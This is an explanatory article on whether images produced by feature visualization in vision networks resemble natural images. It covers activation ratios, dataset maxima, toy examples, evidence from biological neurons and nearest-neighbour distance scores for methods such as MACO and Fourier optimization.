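# Measuring whether optimized images behave like natural images inside a vision network

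## What is an optimized image, and what would make it faithful?

Feature visualization is a way of studying neural networks that process images. A researcher chooses one part of a trained network, and a computer adjusts an image in small steps until that part responds strongly. Researchers use the result, called an optimized image, to illustrate what that part responds to. The idea comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s, Hubel and Wiesel showed pictures to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for a bar of light at particular angles. In *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) describe the modern method as the same search for a preferred stimulus, but for an artificial neuron. Erhan, Bengio and others introduced the method in 2009, and it is now common in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work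 out how a trained network computes its answers.

### From pixels to logits

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels enters an image classifier as 150,528 numbers: a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. The network processes these numbers in a series of layers. Each layer computes many weighted sums of its inputs, typically replaces the negative sums with zero, and passes the results, called the layer's activations, to the next layer. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) writes the whole network as a composition of functions, f = f⁽ᴸ⁾ ∘ … ∘ f⁽²⁾ ∘ f⁽¹⁾, where L is the number of layers.

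In a convolutional network, most layers apply small filters at every position in the image. Each filter produces one channel, a grid of activations that shows where the filter's pattern occurs and how strongly. The classifier in Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman's *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) had five such layers, with 64 filters in the first and 256 in each of the others. These were followed by layers that connect every input to every output, the last of which produced 1,000 numbers, one for each class in ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs used in most of this research. Vision transformers, a newer design, cut the image into patches and mix information among them over a series of layers. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) treats each dimension of a transformer's internal representation as the counterpart of a channel.

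The 1,000 final numbers are the logits, the raw scores for the classes. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total:

P(c) = exp(S_c) / Σₖ exp(S_k)

An optimizer can raise the probability of a class without raising its logit, by lowering the logits of other classes. If a classifier has two classes, cat and dog, with logits of 4 and 3, the probability of "cat" is 73%. Lowering the dog logit to −3 raises that probability to 99.9%, even though the cat logit is still 4. Simonyan and colleagues maximized logits for this reason, and got poorer images when they tried probabilities. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) got similar results in *Feature Visualization*, but left open the possibility that softmax is simply hard to optimize through.

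A unit is the part of the network a researcher wants to illustrate. It can be a neuron (one activation at one position), a whole channel, a logit, or a direction, which is a weighted combination of many activations. Sparse autoencoder features are directions that researchers find by training a second network to rebuild the first network's activations from a few active components. A single number, s(x), measures the unit's response to an image x. For a channel, s(x) might be the average activation over all positions.

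### Activation maximization

The usual form of feature visualization is activation maximization:

x* = argmax over x of [ s(x) − λR(x) ]

The image x* maximizes the expression in brackets. The regularizer R penalizes images that look unnatural in some measurable way, for instance because neighbouring pixels differ sharply, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Simonyan and colleagues used one of the simplest penalties, the sum of the squared pixel values.

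Nobody can solve this equation directly, so the computer climbs toward a solution by gradient ascent, most often from random noise. A round begins with a forward pass: the current image goes through the network, which gives s(x). A backward pass through the same layers then gives the derivative of s with respect to every pixel value, that is, how fast s would rise if that value rose a little. Training a network involves the same backward calculation, except that in training the weights change, whereas here only the image does. Every pixel value then takes a small step:

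x_new = x + η ( ∂s/∂x − λ ∂R/∂x )

Suppose the red value of a pixel is 0.500, the step size η is 0.01, the derivative of s is 2.0 and the penalty term λ ∂R/∂x is 0.5. The new red value is 0.500 + 0.01 × (2.0 − 0.5) = 0.515. All 150,528 values change at once, and the next round starts from the altered image. Olah and colleagues ran 2,560 rounds for each picture, and Zhu and Cangelosi ran 1,000.

Gradient ascent finds a nearby peak, which may not be the highest. The picture therefore depends on the starting noise, R, λ and how the software represents an image, as well as on the unit. Without a regularizer, the results are poor. Nguyen and colleagues show an image that a standard classifier labels "bell pepper" but that looks to a person like fine-grained noise. Olah and colleagues trace part of this noise to the layers that shrink the grid of activations, which imprint a checkerboard pattern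 on the derivatives, but they add that nobody fully understands the noise.

### How the methods differ

Most later methods are designed to remove the noise. The simplest, pixel optimization, treats every pixel value as a free variable and reduces noise either with penalties or by randomly shifting, rotating and rescaling the image before each step. These random changes allow only patterns that survive small movements to build up.

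Any image is a sum of waves, from broad gradients to fine grain, and each wave has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests). The Fourier parametrization of Olah and colleagues adjusts the wave coefficients z instead of adjusting the pixels directly. It converts the coefficients to pixels with x = F⁻¹(z ⊙ w), where F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform and w amplifies the coarse waves so that broad structure develops faster than grain.

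On large recent networks the amplification stops working. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) averaged the spectra of Fourier images for all 1,000 logits of a vision transformer and found much more high-frequency energy than in ImageNet photographs. Their method, MACO, fixes the magnitudes r at the average over natural images and optimizes only the phases φ, with x = F⁻¹(r·exp(iφ)). They let the phase vary because people recognize objects mainly by phase. Natural magnitudes with random phases give something like a cloudy texture, so MACO matches only one statistic of natural images, and the search determines the rest.

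DeepInversion, from Yin, Molchanov and colleagues' *Dreaming to Distill* (2019), starts with a batch of noise images and optimizes them for chosen classes. It penalizes differences between the mean and variance of each layer's activations and their values on the training photographs. It doesn't need the photographs themselves, because the batch-normalization layers in many convolutional networks store running averages of these statistics. The method has no version for hidden units, and Görgün and colleagues report that it does not work on vision transformers. Their method, VITAL, matches the full distribution of activations in a set of reference photographs.

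Methods with a learned prior search only among the outputs of a generative model. Nguyen and colleagues describe a version that adjusts a code of 4,096 numbers, which a generator turns into an image. *DEXTER* (2025) adjusts the words of a prompt for the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion. EnergyDPS, from Zhou, Luo and colleagues' *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), uses the unit's activation to steer a diffusion model. These pictures look the most like photographs, but a viewer can't easily tell which details come from the network under study and which from the generator. Olah and colleagues, Fel and colleagues, and Görgün and colleagues all make this complaint.

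### The step from optimized images to photographs

People who study a classifier mostly want to know how it handles photographs. So when an optimized image shows stripes and strongly activates a unit, they infer that stripes are what activates the unit in photographs too.

One reason to infer what a unit detects from an optimized image is that photographs confound features that appear together. If a unit responds to a picture of a bird on a branch, it may be responding to the bird or the branch, an example Nguyen and colleagues use to show why searching a dataset can be ambiguous. Optimization adds only what raises the activation, so Olah and colleagues hold that it separates causes from mere correlates and shows "what a model is really looking for". If the optimized image contains stripes, this argument shows that the stripes caused the activation in that image. But it doesn't show that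 stripes also activate the unit in photographs, because the search can produce images unlike photographs.

Researchers still make this inference. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) finds the neurons that contributed to a classifier's prediction, makes a MACO image that maximizes the sum of their activations, and treats that image as representing the features behind the prediction. If the neurons respond to something else in photographs, the explanation is wrong even if the image looks good.

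### Four properties

Tests of the inference look for one or more of four properties.

Comparable activation means that the image activates the unit about as strongly as the best photographs do. An image that hardly activates the unit is weak evidence about it. Very high activation is harder to judge. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) optimizes images for a model that predicts brain responses. Its image for a face-selective area produces a predicted response about four times as strong as a portrait photograph does, but the paper adds that the model is not treating the image as a face in any everyday sense.

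Closeness to natural images is measured by distance, usually between activations rather than raw pixels. Models recognize an image if the source classifier, and preferably other classifiers too, assigns it to the intended class. A high logit for that class doesn't guarantee this, because other logits may rise further. Nguyen and colleagues mention that maximizing the logit for "hartebeest", an antelope, tends to raise the logit for "impala" too.

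Similar internal processing means that an optimized image activates much the same units as natural images do on the way to the output. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) reason that if some units respond to paws and others to wings, a good image for a "cat" logit should activate the paw units, as photographs of cats do. They regard this as necessary but not sufficient for trusting the image.

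An optimized image can have some of these properties without the others. Imagine a classifier whose last hidden layer has just three channels, for whiskers, ears and fine stripes, and whose logits are weighted sums of those channels.

| | Weight for "cat" | Weight for "lynx" | Activation on the best cat photograph | Activation on the optimized image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whiskers | 1.0 | 0.5 | 10 | 0 |
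| Ears | 1.0 | 0.5 | 8 | 0 |
| Fine stripes | 0.5 | 0.6 | 4 | 60 |
| "Cat" logit | | | 20 | 30 |
| "Lynx" logit | | | 11.4 | 36 |

The optimized image is a dense pattern of stripes. It passes the activation test, with a cat logit one and a half times the highest that any photograph reaches, but fails the other three. Its lynx logit is higher still, so the classifier labels it "lynx", and other classifiers, with different stripe channels, might label it "doormat". Measured across the three channels, it is about 57 away from the best cat photograph, while a second photograph, with activations of 9, 7 and 6, is less than 3 away. It also fails the route test, because the channels that contribute most of the score for a photographed cat are inactive. An ordinary snapshot of a cat, with activations of 4, 4 and 2, fails the activation test, since its logit of 9 is under half the maximum, but passes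 the other three: it lies near other cat photographs, gets the right label and is processed by the usual route.

The inference depends on some of the four properties more than others. Similar processing is the most directly relevant, because the claim is about how the network arrives at its response to photographs. Recognition applies straightforwardly only to logits, because a hidden unit has no class label to recover. Closeness to natural images is the most debatable, because a line drawing of a cat is far from any photograph in colour and texture but might still activate the whisker and ear channels in the usual way.

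### Fidelity, realism and usefulness

Fidelity to the model, realism and usefulness to people are separate properties, and a method can improve one while harming another. An optimized image is faithful if it shows the features that activate the unit in photographs. It is realistic if it resembles a photograph, and useful if people who study it can then say something correct about the unit.

Fel and colleagues warn against equating realism with faithfulness, even though realism is the main selling point of MACO. They write that realistic images do not necessarily explain a network well, and that an informative image may have to depart from natural statistics and so score worse on their own metrics. Suppose a classifier has learned to detect cats by a faint watermark that was common in its training photographs. A faithful image for the cat logit would be full of watermark and look very little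 like a cat, but a generator trained on photographs might produce a realistic cat instead. Zhou and colleagues concede that their own diffusion-based method may favour plausible pictures and miss evidence that is unnatural but relevant to the model. An image also doesn't need to look like a photograph to be useful. Görgün and colleagues compare some of their images to paintings by Manet, and argue that people can understand what such an image depicts.

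The field's vocabulary adds to the confusion. Zhou and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean that an image strongly activates the unit, and "interpretability" to mean that it is close to natural images. The stripe pattern with a cat logit of 30 is highly faithful by that definition, but not faithful at all by the standard of Geirhos and colleagues, who ask whether the network processes an image the way it processes photographs.

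## Does the image activate its unit more than any photograph does?

In most published comparisons it does, often by a wide margin. Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, searched for images that raise the "goldfish" logit of CaffeNet, an older convolutional classifier. Among more than 1.4 million ImageNet photographs, the highest logit was 40.55, for a picture of a goldfish. Their optimized image reached 72.42. The activation ratio combines the two numbers:

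r = s(x*) / max over x in D of s(x)

Here x* and s are as before, and D is a set of photographs, so the denominator is the dataset maximum. The goldfish image has a ratio of 72.42 / 40.55 = 1.79. Xiao and Kreiman call any image with a ratio above 1 a super stimulus.

### Ratio, percentile and standardized score

Two other measures compare the same activations. The percentile is the percentage of photographs in D that activate the unit less than x* does. The standardized score counts how many standard deviations x* lies above the average photograph:

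z = (s(x*) − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of s over D. Each of these measures breaks down for some units.

The percentile stops at 100, so it is the same for an image just above the dataset maximum and one at eighty times the maximum. Below the maximum, it is more informative than the ratio. For example, the highest goldfish logit among 10,000 randomly chosen photographs was 30.67. That is a ratio of only 0.76, although the photograph activated the unit more than the other 9,999 did.

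The ratio is meaningful only if the unit's activation has a meaningful zero. Many hidden channels have one because their activations can't be negative, but logits don't, because softmax depends only on the differences between them. The imaginary classifier from the previous section had a "cat" logit of 20 on the best photograph and 30 on the optimized image, a ratio of 1.5. Subtracting 15 from every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged but makes the ratio 15 / 5 = 3, and subtracting 25 makes it 5 / −5 = −1. Even with a meaningful zero, a tiny denominator inflates the ratio. If a channel's highest activation on photographs is 0.01, an activation of only 2 on the optimized image gives a ratio of 200. Some units, which Geirhos and colleagues call silent units, never activate on the training set, so their ratio is undefined.

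Adding a constant to every activation doesn't change the standardized score (z), so the arbitrary offset in logits doesn't affect it. But the score can mislead for units that rarely respond. Suppose a unit has an activation of 10 on one photograph in a thousand and 0 on the rest. The mean is 0.01 and the standard deviation is about 0.32, so an ordinary photograph that activates the unit has a z of about 32. For a unit whose activations follow a bell curve, a z of 32 would be far beyond anything in a dataset.

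One odd photograph can also distort the ratio. If the best photograph produces an activation of 50 and the second best 20, an optimized image that produces 40 has a ratio of 0.8, but the ratio becomes 2 if the researcher discards the outlier. Replacing the maximum with the 99th percentile avoids depending on a single image but makes the test easier to pass.

For a channel, the result also depends on how s turns a grid of activations into one number. On a 7 by 7 grid, for example, the best photograph might contain the channel's pattern once, which gives an activation of 20 at one position and 0 at the other 48. The optimized image might repeat a weaker version of the pattern everywhere, which gives 15 at all 49 positions. If s is the highest activation on the grid, the ratio is 15 / 20 = 0.75. If s is the mean, the photograph's value is 20 / 49 = 0.41, the optimized image's is 15, and the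 ratio is almost 37.

Vision transformers raise the same problem. In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) maximize the sum of a feature's activations over all image patches, which is equivalent to maximizing the mean. One fifth-layer feature seems to respond to gravel. The photograph that activates it most shows a lizard on a gravel road, but only the gravel patches activate it, so the mean is well below the peak. The choice between mean and peak matters less in the last layer, because the network has mixed information across patches and the activations are nearly uniform.

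### Why the dataset maximum keeps rising

Adding photographs to D can raise its maximum but never lower it. How fast the maximum rises depends on how quickly high activations become rare. Suppose the share of photographs with an activation above t falls off as e^(−t/b), where b is a constant. Among n photographs, about n·e^(−t/b) then exceed t. The maximum is roughly the t at which this number equals 1, which is b ln n. Every tenfold increase in n raises the maximum by about 2.3b, so it grows without limit.

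Xiao and Kreiman found much the same pattern when they drew larger and larger random samples from ImageNet. The maximum activation grew nearly in proportion to the logarithm of the sample size. For the goldfish unit, it rose from 30.67 in a sample of 10,000 to 40.55 in the full collection. The same optimized image therefore activates the unit 2.36 times as strongly as the top photograph in the sample, but only 1.79 times as strongly as the top photograph in the collection.

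The ratio also depends on which photographs are used. When Xiao and Kreiman sampled from only ten ImageNet categories instead of all 1,000, the maximum activations for units in late layers were significantly lower. They guess that ten categories contain too few of the complex features these units respond to. A ratio therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the dataset.

*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* is an extreme case because it used only two natural references, a portrait photograph and a line drawing of a face. Its fourfold response is relative to the photograph. The paper concludes that the optimizer found something that drives the model harder than photographs can. One photograph can't support that conclusion, because the best of a million might produce a response much closer to that of the optimized image.

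The numerator, the optimized image's activation, also depends on the search algorithm and its starting point. Xiao and Kreiman used a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the images with the highest activations. In the last two CaffeNet layers they tested, two other search algorithms reached significantly higher activations, but in two earlier layers those algorithms reached significantly lower ones. In the deeper layers, starting from a unit's 20 best photographs led to higher final activations than starting from its 20 worst. A measured ratio is therefore a lower bound on the ratio the unit could reach.

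### A linear unit with a ratio near 80

A ratio far above 1 can arise even in the simplest possible unit, as the following illustration with made-up data shows, so it doesn't necessarily mean that something strange is happening inside the network.

Suppose an image consists of 150,528 independent pixel values, each with a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The unit multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results, so s(x) = w·x. The weight vector w has length 1 (the squares of its weights sum to 1), so s(x) also has a standard normal distribution across random images. Among 1.28 million random images, about as many as in the ImageNet training set, the largest s(x) averages 4.9.

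The length of an image is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. Since these squares average 1, a typical image has a length of about √150,528 ≈ 388. Among all images of that length, the one with the highest activation points in exactly the same direction as the weights: x* = 388w. Its activation is 388 (w·w) = 388, and its ratio is 388 / 4.9 ≈ 79. The ratio also depends on the number of images, as it does for real units:

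| Random images in the dataset | Average dataset maximum | Activation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 120 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 101 |
| 50,000 | 4.2 | 92 |
| 1.28 million | 4.9 | 79 |
| 1 billion | 6.1 | 64 |

The gap arises even though this unit is linear. A random image spreads its length over 150,528 independent directions, only one of which affects the unit. Even the best of 1.28 million random images has only 4.9 of its length of 388 in that direction, whereas the optimized image has all of its length there.

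In the same example, the optimized image x* is extreme for one unit and untypical of the data, although its length is typical. If the weights are all the same size, its pixel values are unremarkable too, since each is 1 or −1. x* differs from random images in the activations it produces in this unit and in other units whose weights are perpendicular to w. On a random image, the first unit and most of the others have activations between −2 and 2. On x*, the first unit has an activation of 388 and all of the others are at exactly 0, a combination that no random image comes close to.

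Zhou and colleagues use similar geometry to criticize searches for a single best image. They prove that an image made of d such pixels has a probability of at most e^(−9d/64) of being shorter than half of √d, which is e^(−21,168) for 150,528 pixels. The most probable image has a length of 0 because every pixel is 0, so it is nothing like a sample from the distribution. They call this problem typical-set mismatch. Fixing the length at 388 removes the mismatch in length, but the perpendicular units show that it doesn't make the image typical.

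In real photographs, neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so there are far fewer independent directions. With 2,400 of them, the same calculation would give a ratio of √2,400 / 4.9 = 10. A real network is also far from linear, so the example can't predict its ratios, but it does show that a large ratio needs no special explanation.

### Gaps in trained networks

Xiao and Kreiman provide the broadest comparison. They optimized images for 100 units in each of four layers of seven networks: CaffeNet, a network with the same design trained on photographs of scenes, and five newer convolutional networks. In nearly all of these layers, the optimized images activated their units significantly more than the best photograph in ImageNet did. The exceptions were the early layers of Inception-v3 and Inception-ResNet-v2, where the optimized images did not significantly outperform even the best of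 10,000 random photographs. The search had limited information because the method has to work on living neurons, so it uses only the unit's responses to 10,000 trial images and no derivatives.

Gradient ascent seems to produce larger gaps. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) compares activations for 45 channels of Inception V1, using the method of Olah and colleagues for the optimized images and the most activating of 50,000 ImageNet photographs for the natural ones. The optimized images almost always had activations about ten times as large. The natural figure is slightly below the dataset maximum because it averages a group of top photographs, but activations within that group hardly differ. More importantly, s was the mean over all positions, which favors an image that repeats its pattern everywhere. Some of the factor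 of ten may therefore reflect repetition rather than a stronger response at any one position.

Geirhos and colleagues also observed a large gap between optimized and natural activations in ResNet-50, a convolutional classifier, though they give no ratio. The two ranges of activations were closer together in a ResNet-50 that had gone through adversarial training, which teaches a network to keep its answer when someone deliberately changes the pixel values by small amounts, in this case by up to 4/255 of the brightness range. For some of this network's units, certain photographs gave slightly higher activations than the optimized images.

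The linear unit suggests why adversarial training might have this effect. If the standard deviation of the pixel values is a quarter of the brightness range, a change of 4/255 is about 0.063 standard deviations. With equal-sized weights of 1/388, changing all 150,528 pixels in the favourable direction raises the activation by 150,528 × 0.063 / 388 ≈ 24. A change that a person would hardly notice therefore raises the activation by five times the dataset maximum. If all of a network's units reacted like this, it would be hard to keep the network's outputs stable. Geirhos and colleagues make the related point that robust networks tend to have a lower Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a function's output can change with its input. This explanation is only partial, because adversarial training constrains the network's outputs and not each hidden unit separately.

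Activation measurements for vision transformers are scarce. Ghiasi and colleagues visualized features in 38 models and showed the optimized images beside the photographs that most activate the same features, but they report no activation ratios. Zhou and colleagues report activations for features of a convolutional version of the vision model DINOv3. However, they tuned each method to roughly match the activation of the top four photographs, so the averages over 100 features, which range from 15.3 to 16.5 across three methods, reflect that target rather than what an unconstrained search would reach.

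### Two readings of a high ratio

On the favourable reading, the optimized image isolates what activates the unit. Photographs usually contain a feature once, partly hidden or next to things that lower the activation, while an optimizer can repeat the feature and leave out the rest. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a dataset may lack many of the images that would activate a unit, because the space of possible images is vast. The linear unit fits this reading because its optimized image is an enlarged copy of its weights. No picture could show what the unit computes more accurately, even though the ratio is 79.

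The unfavourable reading is that the image exploits a region that natural inputs never reach, where the unit behaves differently. A small change to the linear unit makes this concrete. Let v be a second direction of length 1, perpendicular to w, and let the new unit be

s(x) = w·x + 10 max(0, v·x − 6)

The second term is zero unless v·x exceeds 6, which happens for about one random image in a billion. On a dataset of 1.28 million images, v almost certainly has no effect, so the new unit responds exactly as the old one did. But the optimizer now finds an image that points almost entirely along v, with an activation of about 3,840 and a ratio of nearly 800.

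These readings differ on whether the pattern in the optimized image also drives the unit at the strengths found in photographs. The ratio can't settle this because it describes only the endpoint of the search. A purely linear unit can have a ratio of 79 or 800, depending on the number of independent directions, so 79 shouldn't be treated as safe or 800 as suspicious. A more direct test is to add the optimized pattern faintly to ordinary images. Adding it with a length of 2 raises the first unit's activation by 2, but almost always raises the second unit's by only 0.2, because v·x stays below the threshold.

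### Evidence from biological neurons

Recordings from brains are another way to test the unfavourable reading. A researcher can fit a model that predicts how neurons respond to images, optimize an image for the model and show it to an animal or a person. If the image merely exploits a quirk of the model, real neurons are unlikely to share that quirk, so they should not respond strongly.

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo did this with macaques in 2019. They optimized images for a model of V4, an intermediate area of the visual cortex. Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) report in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* that the images drove responses in V4 itself. Shinkle and Lescroart extended the approach to humans using fMRI, which tracks brain activity through blood flow. They fitted a model to brain recordings from people watching film clips, optimized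 images for five visual areas, and showed these images to two volunteers in a scanner.

In each volunteer, four of the five areas responded more strongly to images made for them than to images made for the other areas. The difference was statistically significant in three areas for one volunteer and in one area for the other. Shinkle and Lescroart then made images from the average predictions for four people and showed them to four others. Three of the five areas again responded significantly more to their own images. This is good evidence that the images contain something the targeted areas respond to, not just quirks of the model. But the comparison was with other optimized images, not photographs, so it isn't evidence of a ratio above 1.

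Researchers can also skip the model and optimize images using the neurons' own responses. Xiao and Kreiman report that earlier experiments with their method found strong stimuli for macaque neurons in the primary visual cortex and in the inferior temporal cortex, a later area that responds to complex objects. Such experiments avoid the quirks of a model, but the neurons themselves may also behave differently outside the natural range.

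Ratios for neurons have two further weaknesses. First, an animal can view only a small number of photographs. Xiao and Kreiman regard 10,000 presentations as a realistic total for an experiment, and for the goldfish unit, a reference set of that size raised the ratio from 1.79 to 2.36. Second, neurons are noisy. A neuron that fires 20 times on average in response to an image may fire 15 times on one showing and 25 on the next, so the highest count in a long experiment is partly luck. A fair comparison needs fresh, repeated showings of both the optimized image and the best photographs. When Xiao and Kreiman added this kind of noise to CaffeNet, their method still found super stimuli in two layers, but in the output layer it did no better than random photographs.

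### Ratios of 1 and below

If the search had no constraints, a ratio below 1 proves that it missed the maximum, because the best photograph is itself an image the search could have produced. The search may have run for too few steps, started from a poor point or got stuck at a local maximum. With a strong regularizer or a learned prior, the method may instead be unable to produce anything like the best photograph, or the penalty may outweigh the gain in activation. None of these failures shows that the image depicts the wrong feature. A pale, blurred picture of stripes might have a ratio of 0.5 for a stripe detector and still depict the right feature. The percentile helps here, because an image that activates a unit more than 99.99% of photographs do is not a weak stimulus, even if its ratio is low.

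A ratio of exactly 1 does not guarantee that an image is natural. In the experiment with Inception V1, the researchers also stopped some searches as soon as the activations matched those of the top photographs. The resulting images looked no more like photographs than the usual optimized images did. They had much less colour contrast, and hardly any resembled a meaningful feature.

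## How close is a single image to real images of its class?

An optimized image can match the activation of the best photographs and still look nothing like them, so researchers also measure its distance from photographs directly. The simplest check compares the image's frequency spectrum, meaning the strength of the waves that make it up, with that of photographs, and doesn't need a network.

### The frequency spectrum

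Fel and colleagues used this check to find the excess of high-frequency energy in Fourier images for the vision transformer ViT. They averaged the magnitude of each wave over 10,000 images, ten for each logit. The excess didn't appear for older networks such as LeNet and VGG.

In an average over 10,000 images, images with too much grain can cancel out images with too little. *Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies in Deep Network Generated Images* (2019) describes a summary that can be used to check a single image. It averages the magnitudes of all waves of the same frequency, whatever their direction, to give a curve of magnitude against frequency. For natural images, this curve roughly follows a power law. If magnitude is proportional to 1/frequency, for example, waves with 100 cycles across the image are a tenth as strong as waves with 10. Fitting a power law to the high-frequency end gives two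 numbers, the amount of fine detail and how fast it decays, which a researcher can compare with the range found in photographs.

MACO images always pass the averaged check because MACO fixes their Fourier magnitudes at the ImageNet average. The cloudy texture produced by random phases would pass too, so the check doesn't measure anything about the phases the search found. It also doesn't measure how close an image is to its class, because the reference is the average over all of ImageNet.

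### From a spectrum to a distance

The plausibility score of Fel and colleagues compares an optimized image with photographs of the intended class, and it uses the network's activations instead of pixels. The researcher chooses a layer and runs n reference photographs through the network up to that layer. Each photograph gives a list of activations, zᵢ, called its embedding. The optimized image goes through the same layers and gives z*. The score is the distance from z* to its k-th nearest neighbour:

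r_k(x*) = the k-th smallest of ‖z* − z₁‖, …, ‖z* − zₙ‖

A lower score is better. Fel and colleagues set k to 1, so the score is the distance to the closest photograph. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which repeats their evaluation, describes the score as the distance from a sample to a distribution, but one unusual photograph can determine the score when k = 1.

The formula comes from *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022), which used it to flag inputs that a classifier should refuse to label, such as a photograph of something outside its 1,000 classes. Earlier detectors treated each class as a bell-shaped cloud of embeddings and measured the distance to its centre. Sun and colleagues found that the embeddings didn't fit this assumption, so they used nearest neighbours, which work for a cloud of any shape. They took embeddings from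 the penultimate layer, just before the logits, and divided each one by its length before measuring distances. For the full ImageNet training set, they chose k = 1,000.

These choices can reverse a result. Suppose a layer has only two channels, one for whiskers and one for stripes, and four reference photographs of cats have activations of (10, 2), (9, 3), (11, 3) and (3, 9). The last photograph shows a cat half hidden behind a striped curtain. The table gives the distances for four other images before and after normalization, which scales every embedding to length 1.

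| Image | Activations | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 1, normalized | k = 2, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another cat photograph | (10, 4) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Stripe pattern | (3, 10) | 1.0 | 9.2 | 0.03 | 0.92 |
| Exaggerated cat | (30, 8) | 19.6 | 20.9 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Grey card | (1, 1) | 8.2 | 8.2 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

With k = 1, the stripe pattern scores better than a real cat because it happens to lie next to the curtain photograph, but with k = 2 it scores much worse. A larger k makes such accidents less likely, but it also gives a worse score to an image that correctly shows a rare variety of the class.

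Normalization matters most for the last two rows. The exaggerated cat's activations are about three times too strong, so without normalization it appears farther from cats than the grey card does. Normalizing leaves only the proportions between channels, and by that measure the exaggerated cat is very close to cats. Neither distance is fully correct, because the unnormalized one partly remeasures the activation ratio, and the normalized one doesn't show when an image activates the network far more strongly than any photograph does.

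The distance also depends on the layer. Suppose the next layer has one channel that adds the whisker and stripe activations. The four photographs then have activations of 12, 12, 14 and 12, and the stripe pattern has 13. The pattern's distance at k = 2 falls from 9.2 to 1, because adding the two activations removes the difference between a striped cat and stripes alone.

Sun and colleagues measured how much normalization helps in a ResNet-50 trained to group images of the same class together. They set a threshold that 95% of ImageNet photographs pass and counted how many images from four other collections also pass. Normalization cut that share from about 99% to 38%. In an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, also with normalization, the share was 55% overall, but 11% for textures and 78% for photographs of places. The low figure for textures is encouraging because many optimized images look like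 textures. In a vision transformer, however, 40% of the textures passed.

They also prove that, under certain assumptions, thresholding this distance is equivalent to the best possible decision based on estimated densities. One assumption is that outside images are spread evenly over the regions where real data are rare. Optimized images violate this assumption because a search selects them for their effect on the same network used to measure the distance.

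### The published scores

Fel and colleagues scored 500 images per method on each of three models, with each image maximizing a different ImageNet logit. FlexiViT is a vision transformer that accepts patches of various sizes, and ResNetV2 is a convolutional network.

| Method | FlexiViT | ViT | ResNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 1,473 | 1,097 | 1,248 |
| Fourier | 1,815 | 1,817 | 1,837 |
| Pixel optimization | 1,866 | 1,920 | 1,933 |

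MACO images are the closest to the photographs on every model, with distances 19%, 40% and 32% below those of Fourier images. Fourier images have distances only 3% to 5% below those of pixel-optimized images, and the results include no measure of spread to show whether this small gap is reliable. The comparison excludes methods with a learned prior, on the grounds that a generator trained on photographs would get a low distance regardless of what its images revealed about the network.

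The order of the methods is more informative than the distances themselves. The same paper scores variants of MACO with components removed, using FlexiViT. In that comparison, the complete method gets 571.68, compared with 1,473 in the main results, and Fourier images get 673.3, compared with 1,815. Even the worst variant, at about 736, has half the distance of the best method in the main results. MACO still beats Fourier, but the distances are smaller by a factor of about 2.6, and the paper doesn't explain why. Using a different layer could cause this, but the paper specifies only "intermediate layers". The embeddings also can't have been normalized in the usual way, because two vectors of length 1 are never more than 2 apart.

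### Photographs and noise as baselines

To interpret MACO's distance of 1,473 on FlexiViT, a researcher needs the scores of noise and of held-out photographs (images of the class that are not in the reference set) on the same layer. Fel and colleagues report neither, so their published numbers don't show whether MACO's images are closer to photographs or to noise. If held-out photographs scored 1,400 and noise scored 1,900, MACO would be 15% of the way from photographs to noise, and Fourier 83%. If photographs scored 300 and noise 2,000, the figures would be 69% and 89%, and both methods would be closer to noise.

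Noise is an imperfect ceiling on distance because, like the grey card, it may activate a layer so weakly that it lies closer to the photographs than a strong optimized image does. Photographs of other classes are therefore a useful second comparison. If an image made for the "tabby cat" logit is no closer to tabby photographs than a typical picture of a lorry is, its distance is not evidence that it depicts a cat.

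The held-out score isn't a strict floor either, because an optimized image can be closer to its nearest neighbour than real photographs are to theirs. Suppose each embedding in a class consists of 768 independent standard normal numbers, and the reference set contains 1,300 photographs. A held-out photograph is then about 36 away from its nearest neighbour in the reference set. The centre of the class is only about 25 away from its nearest neighbour, even though no photograph lies near the centre. An optimized image that averages the class could therefore score better than real photographs while resembling none of them.

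A copy of a reference photograph gets the best possible score, a distance of 0 when k = 1, but it shows nothing that the photograph didn't already show. Pixel optimization from random noise is unlikely to reproduce a photograph. Copying is more likely when a search starts from a photograph, or when a generator has memorized some of its training images.

Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020), in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*, developed a test for this problem that also works as a general baseline. It needs three sets of images: the training photographs, held-out photographs and generated images. For every held-out and every generated image, the researcher finds the distance to the nearest training photograph, then computes

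Δ = the probability that a random generated image is farther away than a random held-out photograph

If generated images are distributed like photographs, Δ is 0.5. A value well below 0.5 indicates copying, and a value well above it means the images are too far from real ones. With 500 images of each kind, chance typically moves the estimate by about 0.02, so a value of 0.6 would clearly indicate that the generated images are too far away. Because Δ depends only on which distance is larger, multiplying all distances by 2.6 wouldn't change it.

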